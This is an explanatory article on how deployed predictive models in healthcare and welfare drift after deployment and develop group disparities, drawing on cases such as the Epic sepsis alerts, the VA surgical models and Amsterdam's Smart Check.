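# Monitoring deployed predictive models for distribution shift and emerging group disparities

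## What can change after a predictive model is deployed

A predictive model is a rule, usually fitted to past records by statistics or machine learning, that uses what an organisation knows about a person to estimate something it does not know yet, such as whether a patient will develop an infection or a borrower will repay. Hospitals, lenders and public agencies often train a model once, deploy it (put it into use) and then leave it unchanged for years. Meanwhile, the people it scores, the illnesses or debts it predicts and the computer systems that supply its data all change. The model can then become less accurate, or begin to err more for one group than for another. Distribution shift, or dataset shift, is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it now receives. Monitoring is routine measurement meant to detect its consequences.

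In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off alerts from a widely used model that flags patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model came from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) attributed spurious alerts to changes in the hospital's patients during the pandemic, and wrote that this shift had altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis. One of them chaired the committee that made the decision, so the account is first-hand, but it is a few sentences in a letter and gives no counts of alerts or errors.

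In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the same Epic model in four health systems, including Michigan's, before and after each hospital's first Covid-19 case. Daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 three weeks before the first case to 1,363 three weeks after it. Over the same period, the number of patients in the hospitals fell from 10,159 to 6,634, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

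The second paper does not fully explain the first. Its 43% figure describes 24 hospitals, not the one that turned off its model, and Wong and colleagues did not check whether the alerts were right. The share of patients with alerts rose partly because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed fairly healthy patients from the denominator. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would make 14%, not 21%. The rest of the rise has to come from extra patients with high scores. They may have been sicker people who needed the attention, or people whose Covid-19 symptoms merely resembled sepsis, and a count of alerts does not show which.

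### Scores, thresholds and measures of error

Epic's model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, an author of both papers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score reflects the percent chance of sepsis within the next six hours. A threshold determines which scores prompt action, and Michigan used 6 for inpatients. The outcome, or label, is the later record of what the model tries to predict. A group is any set of people whose results one wants to examine separately, for example by sex, age, ethnicity or diagnosis.

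Most of the usual measures are calculated from a table that compares the model's flags with the recorded outcomes. Here is an invented example for 1,000 patients and a model that predicts readmission within 30 days.

| | Readmitted | Not readmitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of patients who came back, is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The selection rate, the share the model flags, is 15%. Of the 100 patients who came back, the model had flagged 60, a true positive rate (called sensitivity in medical papers) of 60%. Of the 900 who did not come back, it had flagged 90, a false positive rate of 10%. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who came back, here 60 of 150, or 40%. Accuracy is the share of all patients the model classified correctly,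 here 870 of 1,000, or 87%.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of them with sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the model had a true positive rate of 62% and a false positive rate of 12.4%. Per 1,000 stays, that means about 20 correct flags among the 33 stays with sepsis and about 120 false flags among the other 967. Precision was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

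Checking calibration requires the scores themselves. A model is calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a 20% chance, about 20% go on to have the outcome. The crudest check divides the number of outcomes observed by the total number the model predicted. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) tracked this ratio monthly for a readmission model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The ratio showed no trend for two and a half years and then perhaps began to fall. They point out that a falling ratio could mean the model was going out of date or that the hospital was getting better at preventing readmissions.

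A group gap is the difference in any one of these measures between two groups. Suppose the 100 readmitted patients in the table are 50 men and 50 women, and the model flagged 35 of the men and 25 of the women. The true positive rate is 70% for men and 50% for women, a gap of 20 points that the overall rate of 60% does not show.

### How a population can change

The standard vocabulary for shifts starts from the joint distribution $P(X, Y, A)$, which states how often each combination of inputs $X$, outcome $Y$ and group $A$ turns up. One can split it into factors:

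$$P(X,Y,A) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A)\,P(Y \mid X, A)$$

The size of each group, the characteristics of its members, and the chance of the outcome for a person with given inputs can all change after a model is deployed. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) names shifts according to which of these factors changes.

If only $P(A)$ changes, the group proportions are different. For example, after a city hospital takes over several rural clinics, rural patients will make up a larger share of the patients its model scores, even if the patients within each group are the same as before.

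Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs while $P(Y \mid X, A)$ stays the same. For example, a lender advertises to students and receives more applications from people with short credit histories, but someone with a given history and income is as likely to default as last year. *Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2023) defines an asymmetric version, in which only one group's inputs shift. This can happen when the training data covered one group thoroughly and the other only in part, so that the second group's inputs in deployment are quite different from those in the training data.

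In concept shift, $P(Y \mid X, A)$ changes, so the same inputs correspond to different outcome probabilities. When a recession starts, for example, an applicant with the same salary and debts becomes a worse credit risk. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues) cites an English analysis in which a heart-disease model drifted out of calibration over the years, most plausibly because more people were taking statins, which lower cholesterol.

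Label shift relies on a different split of the same distribution, $P(A)\,P(Y \mid A)\,P(X \mid Y, A)$. Here the outcome becomes more or less common, while people who have it look as they always did, and so do people who don't. Flu in winter is the everyday example: there is more of it, but a flu patient in January coughs and runs a fever much like one in October. The fixed $P(X \mid Y, A)$ does not protect the predicted probabilities. By Bayes' rule, when the base rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the odds for every patient rise by a factor of 2.25, and someone whose true risk was 20% now has a risk of 36%. Strictly, then, label shift also changes the chance of the outcome for given inputs. The separate name is worth keeping because the change has such a simple form that a correction for it can be simple too. (How each group measure responds to each kind of shift is a matter for the choice of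 measures.)

Barrainkua and colleagues think most shifts in practice are compound, combining more than one of these types of change. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), which reports the consensus of an expert group convened by the British medicines regulator, gives the example of Covid-19 vaccination, which made the disease both rarer and less deadly for those infected. The Michigan letter also describes a compound shift. New kinds of patients arrived, which is a change in inputs, and fever no longer indicated what it had before, which is concept shift.

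The population can also change because someone decides to score different people. Davis and colleagues tracked the number needed to screen for Vanderbilt's suicide risk model. This is the number of flagged patients a clinician must assess to find one true case (one divided by precision). The monthly median was 19 in the first year. The number jumped in February 2021 because the hospital had started applying the model to a much broader population, and the median afterwards was 136. Among the original kind of patient the figure was 22, which suggests that the model itself had deteriorated little.

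### Faults in the data, and changes to the model

Sometimes only the way data are recorded changes. Suppose a laboratory switches its blood glucose reports from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre. A healthy reading of 90 becomes 5, and a model trained on the old unit treats a well patient as one in mortal danger. Formally, this is a large concept shift, since a recorded 5 now goes with a very different chance of death. But the patients have not changed, and the fix is to convert the new readings to the old unit. Retraining the model on a mixture of old and new readings would make things worse.

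New coding systems can also change the recorded prevalence of many diagnoses at once. The supplement by Finlayson and colleagues cites an analysis of insurance claims from more than 18 million adults around the time US hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. In that analysis, the prevalence of one in six diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell by more than 20%. The supplement also describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care whose performance dropped suddenly when the hospital replaced its data-management software. The new software recorded the same measurements in slightly different ways, and changing how the inputs entered the model let it work with both systems.

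Changes to the equipment that produces a model's input data can also affect its output. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) studied a commercial model that reads breast-screening images and decides which women to recall for further tests. The model's recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines, although the model itself had not changed. De Vries and colleagues brought the rate down from 47.7% to 13.0% by recalibrating the decision threshold, and concluded that each version of the machine's software needed its own threshold.

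All of these faults produced a jump, but one affecting QRISK2, a British calculator that estimates a person's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, may not have. A letter from NHS England, reprinted in Pulse's *In full: Advice from NHS to practices affected by QRISK2 IT error*, explains that the records system SystmOne filled in the calculator from patients' notes using wrong code mappings. The supplier found the errors in April 2016, and scores going back to 2009 might have been inaccurate. If the mappings were wrong from the first day, a chart of live scores over time would not have shown the fault, because there was no earlier period of correct mapping to compare with. Scores from data that doctors typed in by hand were correct, so comparing them with the automatically filled scores might have revealed it.

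Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) gives the largest estimate of the number of patients affected. The regulator, the MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk to patients low, and according to the NHS letter the typical error was relatively small. The harm was concentrated among people whose scores the error moved across the threshold at which doctors consider treatment.

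That threshold can change too. Until 2014, official British guidance recommended statins above a ten-year risk of 20%; since then, the threshold has been 10%. Lowering it puts many more people above the threshold, even if the population and the calculator stay the same. Rotalinti and colleagues classify a changed threshold as concept drift, but it fits badly there because it does not change the probability of heart disease for given inputs. It is better to treat it, like a new version of the model, as a change to the system.

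A supplier's unannounced update to a model can be hard to recognize. A hospital that sees scores jump overnight would reasonably suspect a change in its patients or data, when in fact the model has changed. Davis and colleagues note that suppliers of proprietary models may document them poorly and bar hospitals from adjusting them, and they ask for open notice of updates. They mention one surgical risk calculator that displays a banner about recent changes. If the model's version number were stored with every score, the hospital could check within minutes whether an update had caused the jump.

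An alert alone rarely shows which kind of change has happened. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a website whose model predicts which customers will leave. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, in which case the engineer can wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how young users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have changed a data format, so that visits are no longer logged correctly. The statistic is the same in all three cases, so the engineer has to check the campaign calendar and the error logs to find the cause.

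### Harmless and harmful shifts

A shift is harmful, in the sense that matters for monitoring, if it worsens a chosen measure of performance by more than a set tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, write this as

$$R_T(f) > R_S(f) + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

where $R_S(f)$ is the average loss of the model $f$ (its error rate, for instance) on the reference data, $R_T(f)$ is the same quantity on current data, and $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the tolerance. They argue that alarms should depend on this distinction and not on whether the shift is of the covariate or the label kind. Tests built on it come into play once outcomes arrive.

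One of their simulated examples shows that a large shift can be harmless by one measure and harmful by another. Cases with and without the outcome form two well-separated clusters, and the share with the outcome falls from 70% to 30%. Any test that compares the inputs before and after the shift would find an enormous difference. A model that draws its line halfway between the clusters misclassifies about 2.3% of each, so its accuracy stays at 97.7%, but its precision falls from 99% to 95%. That drop matters to someone who has promised that 97% of flags will be correct, even though someone concerned only with accuracy can ignore the shift. Whether a shift is harmless therefore depends on the measure and tolerance that someone has chosen.

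Problems can also arise in practice when a model remains accurate. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that under covariate drift, a model may still rank patients correctly and be calibrated well enough not to need refitting, while the number of patients above the treatment threshold rises or falls a great deal. A clinic with a fixed number of appointments could then have too many patients to treat or too few to fill its appointments.

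It is hard to predict which changes will harm a model's performance. Finlayson and colleagues list a new high-sensitivity test for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage, among the changes that require models to be updated. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in a model that predicts death in hospital, using data from seven Toronto hospitals. They detected no shift at the two hospitals that had upgraded to the new troponin test. At another hospital, they detected a shift when the number of orders changed for two other blood tests, BNP (a marker of heart strain) and D-dimer (a marker of clotting), and the model's performance fell for several groups of patients. For patients with respiratory disease, the AUROC, which is the chance that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, dropped by 0.12.

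A harmful change is easiest to miss when it affects only a small group. If a group makes up 10% of the people scored, and the model's accuracy for it falls from 80% to 65% while accuracy for everyone else stays at 80%, overall accuracy falls only to 78.5%. Many monitoring schemes would treat that drop as noise, and there would be no drop at all if accuracy for the other 90% rose by 1.7 points over the same months. The effect on overall accuracy is the group's share multiplied by the group's change, so the smaller the group, the further its accuracy can fall before the overall figure moves noticeably. Davis and colleagues call this kind of uneven deterioration fairness drift, meaning a change in the gap between groups over time after deployment.

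Overall accuracy can also fall when the model has not become less accurate for any group. If a model is 80% accurate for one group and 65% for another, and the second group grows from 10% to 30% of the people scored, overall accuracy drops by three points even though accuracy within each group is unchanged. Distinguishing a change in the mix of groups from a change in accuracy within a group requires separate figures for each group. These are hard to interpret for small groups, which produce so few outcomes that their figures fluctuate from month to month.

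### Monitoring and audits

Leest and colleagues define monitoring as a continuous process that uses live data, unlike the evaluation developers typically do before deployment. In most organisations, monitoring has to be largely automatic and inexpensive to run, so it relies on measures such as alert counts, average inputs, and error rates once outcomes are known. An audit is a deeper examination, either scheduled or prompted by an event, in which people pull records, recompute scores and investigate why a figure changed.

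The QRISK2 incident led to something close to an audit. The supplier rebuilt the code mappings, recalculated patients' scores and sorted those affected into four classes by clinical urgency. NHS England estimated that an average practice might have to review up to about 100 people. Routine monitoring charts do not recalculate scores or sort patients in this way. In the sepsis episode, nurses were the first to raise the problem, complaining of too many alerts. A monitoring system could have produced the daily alert count that Wong and colleagues later assembled, but finding out how many of the 1,363 alerts a day were wrong would have taken an audit of patients' records.

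The two tasks often fall to different people. Rotalinti and colleagues describe manufacturers as having the main duty to monitor medical devices. Regulators usually use audits and reporting duties to check that someone else is monitoring the models, rather than monitoring them directly.

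## Group gaps that appeared in use: surgical risk models and a welfare screening model

Showing that a gap between groups has changed requires many years of outcomes and enough people in the smaller group to calculate a usable figure for each period. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used such records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which treats veterans nationwide, to follow three surgical risk models for ten years. The city of Amsterdam had only a few months of live data on its welfare screening model, but a flag from that model could lead to a real investigation.

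### Ten years of surgical predictions

The VA data cover 1,739,666 operations on about a million patients between 2013 and 2023. Davis and colleagues took inputs and outcomes from the American College of Surgeons' risk calculator, which surgeons use to tell patients how likely the common complications are. They built three random forests (models that average the predictions of many decision trees), one each for death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They trained each model on 70% of the 2013 operations, tested it on another 20%, and then ran it unchanged on operations from the next ten years. Every quarter, they calculated its errors for all patients and separately by self-reported race and sex. The inputs did not include race or ethnicity. The scores did not affect anyone's care, because the researchers computed them afterwards from stored records.

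They also kept a second version of each model up to date. They monitored calibration across the whole population with an adaptive-window drift detector, which raises an alarm when recent errors have grown. After each alarm, they used a statistical procedure to decide whether to leave the model alone or rescale its predicted probabilities in one of three ways. Over the decade, they recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Neither the detector nor the procedure accounted for race or sex, and Davis and colleagues describe this as current practice.

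The errors differed by sex from the start. In the 2013 test data, the models were more accurate for women than for men, by 12.5 percentage points for death, 9.6 for readmission and 9.0 for pneumonia. Yet the true positive rate was 14 points lower for women in the readmission model and 18 points lower in the pneumonia model. Women had these complications less often, so a single threshold for everyone tends to flag fewer women, with fewer false alarms but more missed cases. The differences by race were much smaller. The mortality and pneumonia models were 2.0 and 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients than for White patients, and the readmission model showed no clear difference.

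Accuracy needs careful reading here, because the outcomes are rare. If $b$ is the base rate, then

$$\text{accuracy} = b \times \text{TPR} + (1-b) \times (1-\text{FPR})$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. About 2.3% of patients developed pneumonia. If the true positive rate fell by ten points, accuracy would fall by only about 0.2 points, whereas a ten-point rise in the false positive rate would lower it by nearly ten. An accuracy gap in these models is therefore almost entirely a gap in false alarms. It gives next to no information about whose pneumonia the model misses.

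### Gaps that widened, held steady or narrowed

The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and White patients after 2013, but faster for Black patients. The model was slightly more accurate for Black patients at first, so the faster decline would have closed that gap and then made the model more accurate for White patients. The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three original models. Since accuracy was higher for women at the start, false alarms most likely grew faster among men.

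Of the three original models, the readmission model lost the most overall performance, but its gaps between Black and White patients stayed about the same. A drop in overall performance would therefore have been a poor guide to whether a racial gap had opened.

The pneumonia model's calibration gap between women and men narrowed over the decade because calibration worsened for men while holding steady for women. Davis and colleagues measured calibration with the integrated calibration index, which is the average distance between the predicted probability and how often the outcome occurs among patients with similar predictions. A lower value is better. The model's accuracy gap between women and men grew over the same period.

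Updating for the whole population had no consistent effect on these gaps.

| Gap | Original model | With population-wide updating |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia: accuracy, Black and White patients | Widened | Accuracy improved for both, but the gap remained |
| Readmission: accuracy and calibration, Black and White patients | Broadly stable | No change in typical size |
| Readmission: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Returned to near its 2013 size |
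| Death: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, women and men | Widened | No detectable effect |
| Pneumonia: calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Roughly constant, so larger in later years than in the original model |

The way the updates work partly explains this. Rescaling changes a given score the same way for every patient. If the threshold stays fixed, this usually has the same effect as moving the threshold on the original scores, which can remove false alarms in every group but doesn't directly control the difference between groups. Men also outnumbered women in the data by ten to one, so a correction fitted to all patients is fitted almost entirely to men. In the pneumonia model, the correction improved calibration more for men than for women, which undid the earlier narrowing of the gap between them. A hospital that compared the two versions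 only by the size of that gap would have kept the one with worse predictions.

Updating the readmission model also had a drawback. The readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3% over the period, while the original model's true positive rate rose and its accuracy fell, as expected if it was flagging too many people. The updates restored accuracy but lowered the true positive rate below its 2013 level. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a readmission than to raise a false alarm.

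For the pneumonia model in the table, Davis and colleagues tested whether updating changed the accuracy gap between women and men and found no effect (P values of 0.73 to 0.75). They write in their discussion that updating reduced some of this gap, but the test results deserve more weight.

### How firm the surgical results are

Even this dataset is small once it is divided by group and quarter. The VA operated on about 3,700 women in an average quarter, and at most about 36 of them died within 30 days. With 36 deaths, a true positive rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 13 points. In the 2013 test data, the 95% interval for the difference between women and men in the share of deaths flagged ran from 22 points worse for women to 22 points better. The false positive rate is calculated from thousands of patients each quarter, so the study could detect drift in false alarms far more easily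 than drift in missed deaths. For patients who were neither Black nor White, the numbers were too small for any comparison by race.

Davis and colleagues call their work exploratory. They did not correct for the number of tests, though they used a stricter threshold than usual (P below 0.01). They ran 108 tests, covering nine measures, three outcomes and two group comparisons for both the original and updated models. At that threshold, chance alone would produce about one false trend. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the accuracy gaps by sex, which widened in all three original models. The pneumonia gap by race calls for a little more caution because it is a single finding.

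The tests were also designed to detect linear trends, so they could miss a gap that opened during 2020, when the pandemic disrupted outcome rates, and then closed again. They would be less sensitive to a change at the very end of the series, and the calibration gaps by race in the pneumonia and readmission models did grow during 2023. With about 40,000 operations a quarter, even a drift too small to affect anyone's care could produce a low P value.

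### How Amsterdam built and corrected Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may pass it to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home. Harry Bodaar, a city adviser, said that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that in 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening, so that it could investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those investigated. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the unusual access that journalists had for this story. The investigative newsroom sent its tests to city officials, who ran them on the real applicants' data and returned only totals.

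The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. The model's 15 inputs included earlier benefit claims, assets and the number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. The label was whether an application had been "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they ordinarily dealt with, a gap that Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies as another weakness.

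That difference affects how to interpret the city's threshold of 0.56, above which it sent applications for investigation. Suppose that 7% was also the true share of applications worth investigating, and that the training cases differed from ordinary ones only in how common the label was. By Bayes' rule, an application scoring 0.56 would then have at most about a 9% chance of being worth investigating. Both assumptions are rough, but a model trained on such a selected set will tend to flag far too many ordinary applicants unless someone corrects for the selection.

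The city chose to measure fairness by the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. (The false positive rate divides by only those who did nothing wrong.) City officials reasoned that needless investigations are a burden that should fall evenly across groups. Lighthouse Reports gives shares of 13.7% for Dutch applicants and 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants under the original model.

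The city then ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. In the May 2022 results, applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The team also ran this comparison on its caseworkers, which organisations seldom do before deployment. The caseworkers showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

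To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Among past cases labeled investigation-worthy, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. This weakens the link between nationality and the label, so inputs that correlate with nationality become less useful to the model. On the 2021–22 applications, reweighting made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. The city did not try to correct the other gaps. Lighthouse Reports found that one of them, between full-time parents and other applicants, had grown, and the city had not checked for it.

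### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, but the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a government list of public-sector algorithms, gives April to July. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at identifying applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

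Lighthouse Reports' methodology gives the 22% figure without the numbers of men and women behind it, so its uncertainty can only be estimated under assumptions. If there were 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the 95% interval would run from women being 8% less likely than men to be wrongly flagged to 61% more likely, which includes no difference. If it instead wrongly flagged 20% of the men and 24.4% of the women, the interval would run from 1% to 47% more likely. So the pilot was probably too small to estimate the size of the gap precisely, and perhaps too small to establish its direction.

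The cause of the reversal is uncertain too. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which would account for the extra flags, but finds the change in direction harder to explain. Applicants in 2023 may have differed from those of 2021–22. Judgements about who had been wrongly flagged may have changed once the investigations were real. Or the reweighting may have overfitted the earlier data. Only the first two are changes over time, so Smart Check is not a proven case of fairness drift. It does show that a satisfactory fairness test on one year's applications did not hold for the next set.

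A parallel check by caseworkers would have helped to separate these explanations, but accounts differ on whether there was one. Pulitzer Center reports that a human was to review the same application at the same time, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced manual screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. According to the Algorithm Register entry, enforcement staff checked every application that the model flagged, and other staff handled the rest and could still refer one for investigation. Both accounts could therefore be partly right, since people saw all the applications, but apparently after the model had labelled them. Those reviews are enough to count wrongful flags, but not to determine what caseworkers would have done with the same 1,600 applications without the model's label, or to reliably identify the cases that the model missed.

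When the city re-ran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Some results for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding would explain, although the conclusions were substantially the same.

### The decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the council in November 2023 that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot whose algorithm contained enormous bias. (Lighthouse Reports' overview puts the end of the whole project a year later, in the autumn of 2024.)

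Some critics objected long before there were any results. In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, asked the city to drop the experiment. It wrote that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, argued that reweighting by nationality could leave a model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women or migrant women in certain postal codes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The pilot's size supports his point about detection, since 1,600 applications are barely enough to compare men with women. Better measurement would not address his deeper objection that a city should not use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do.

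Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, accepted that the city could not rule out that the model was discriminating. He and others on the team saw this as a reason to keep testing and refining it for perhaps another 12 months. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, described stopping as "a bit like no decision", since it returned the city to a manual process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals.

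Testing the model on four times as many applications, roughly a year's worth at the pilot's pace, would have narrowed the first of the two intervals above to between 6% and 40%, enough to establish that women were worse off. At the same assumed error rates, the model would also have wrongly flagged about 700 people. The city could have avoided most of that harm by scoring new applications in the background while caseworkers went on deciding, as long as it re-examined a sample of the flagged cases without consequences, as it had before the pilot. That would have met de Koning's wish for more evidence, but it would not have addressed de Zwart's objection. Berkers's complaint holds either way, because the manual process has had no comparable correction and the city has repeatedly postponed its promised report on human bias.

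### A hospital warning system examined by social group

CHARTwatch, an early warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, has been in use far longer than Smart Check was. It estimates which patients on the general medicine wards are likely to die or need intensive care, and alerts staff. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that unanticipated deaths fell by 26% after CHARTwatch's introduction, but this figure is for the whole ward and doesn't show which patients benefited.

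In *Evaluating sociodemographic bias in a deployed machine-learned patient deterioration model*, Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2025) compared a period before deployment with one from late 2020 to mid-2022. For the earlier period, they worked out which patients the model would have flagged. They grouped patients by age, sex, homelessness and neighbourhood characteristics. The true positive rate was broadly similar across the groups. False alarms were more common among the oldest patients than among younger ones, but did not differ meaningfully by sex, homelessness or neighbourhood.

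The most striking change was in new code status orders, which record whether staff should attempt resuscitation. After the alerts, the share of homeless patients with a new order rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, while other patients showed no significant change. The hospital had paired the alerts with a set response that included talking to patients about their goals of care, and Colacci and colleagues think this may have prompted conversations that staff had previously missed with homeless patients. That is plausible, but the number of orders does not show how well they matched the patients' wishes. Comparing error rates would not have revealed the change, because it concerns what staff did with the alerts.

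Deaths in hospital among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, after weighting to make the two periods comparable. Colacci and colleagues found no significant differences within the separate groups, but with so few deaths, this is weak evidence that all the groups benefited equally. They had no reliable data on race, so they used neighbourhood measures instead. They also lacked data on how clinicians had responded to individual alerts.

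The evaluation compares two periods and does not track the gaps each quarter, so it tests for unfairness in a deployed system but cannot rule out drift. The technical side of CHARTwatch received closer attention. *From compute to care*, the development team's account of the deployment, reports 52.5 hours of downtime out of 14,016, an availability of 99.6%, but availability does not measure whether errors shift from one group to another.

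### How common fairness drift is

Nobody can yet estimate how often gaps between groups drift in deployed models. In the VA study, the accuracy gap between women and men drifted in all three models, but the three shared one health system, largely the same inputs and the same patients, so they are closer to one observation than to three. The Amsterdam evidence comes from a single short pilot, and the cause of the gap there is uncertain. An estimate would require repeated measurements from a broad sample of deployed models, including the many that nobody has had a reason to investigate.

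Few studies measure group gaps in deployed models over time. *KAISEN* (2026), which applies a change-detection method to group gaps in clinical models, notes that most audits examine a model at a single time, and describes its own contribution as an initial probe. *Evaluation of a National Health Service Machine-Learning Model for Hypertension Case-Finding* examines a deployed British model by demographic group, but over only one year. In the public sector, *Applied and Filtered* (2026) finds comparatively few independent evaluations of deployed systems. It is itself an exception, since it uses five years of real decisions to audit a public employment system and compares groups over time.

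Published cases are not a representative sample, and they could overstate or understate the problem. Journalists and researchers may be drawn to systems that have gone wrong. They also depend on organisations that keep good records and share them with outsiders, as the VA and Amsterdam did, and those organisations may be more careful than others. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. Neither organisation would have had figures showing even a large increase in its model's group gaps.

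## Choosing which group differences to monitor

The Veterans Affairs study tracked accuracy, error rates and calibration, and some gaps widened while others narrowed in the same model. Amsterdam judged Smart Check mainly by the share of each group that it wrongly flagged. The choice of measure matters because each one responds to only some changes in a population, so a shift can open a wide gap in one measure while the gap in another stays at exactly zero.

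### How base rates affect the measures

Take a group with base rate $p$. The model flags a fraction TPR of the people who have the outcome, who make up a share $p$ of the group, and a fraction FPR of everyone else. Adding the two gives

$$\text{selection rate} = p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}$$

Only the first term consists of correct flags, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{\text{selection rate}}$$

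Now suppose a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in each of two groups, and the base rate is 10% in both. It flags 8% + 9% = 17% of each group, with a precision of 8/17, or 47%. Then the base rate in one group doubles to 20%, while people with the outcome look the same as before and so do people without it. The model now flags 16% + 8% = 24% of that group, and precision there rises to 16/24, or 67%. A gap of 7 points has opened in the selection rate and one of 20 points in precision. The gap in error rates is still zero. (The share wrongly flagged, Amsterdam's measure, would fall from 9% to 8%.)

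If a model begins to flag one group 40% more often than the other while its error rates stay the same, a team that monitors only error rates will correctly report no change in them. Monitoring selection rates would reveal the difference.

The precision formula is easier to interpret when written in odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

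If two groups have different base rates but the same error rates, the model's precision must differ between them, unless it produces no false positives. An organisation therefore cannot require a zero gap in every measure. *KAISEN* reports all the main measures and leaves each institution to decide which gaps it finds unacceptable. That is reasonable for an audit, but someone setting up an alarm has to decide in advance which gaps should trigger it.

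### When error rates stay the same

The example is a case of a more general result from Asiaee and Aryan (2026), *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*. They assume label shift within each group, meaning that $P(X \mid Y, A)$ stays fixed while each group's base rate may change by its own amount. Within each group, the scores then keep the same distribution among people who have the outcome and among those who don't, so any fixed threshold produces the same true and false positive rates as before. If those rates were equal across groups at deployment, they remain equal however far the base rates move.

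Equal selection rates are much more fragile. The selection rate is a straight line in $p$ with slope TPR − FPR, so if two groups start with equal selection rates, they will still have equal rates after the shift only if

$$\Delta p_0\,(\text{TPR}_0-\text{FPR}_0) = \Delta p_1\,(\text{TPR}_1-\text{FPR}_1)$$

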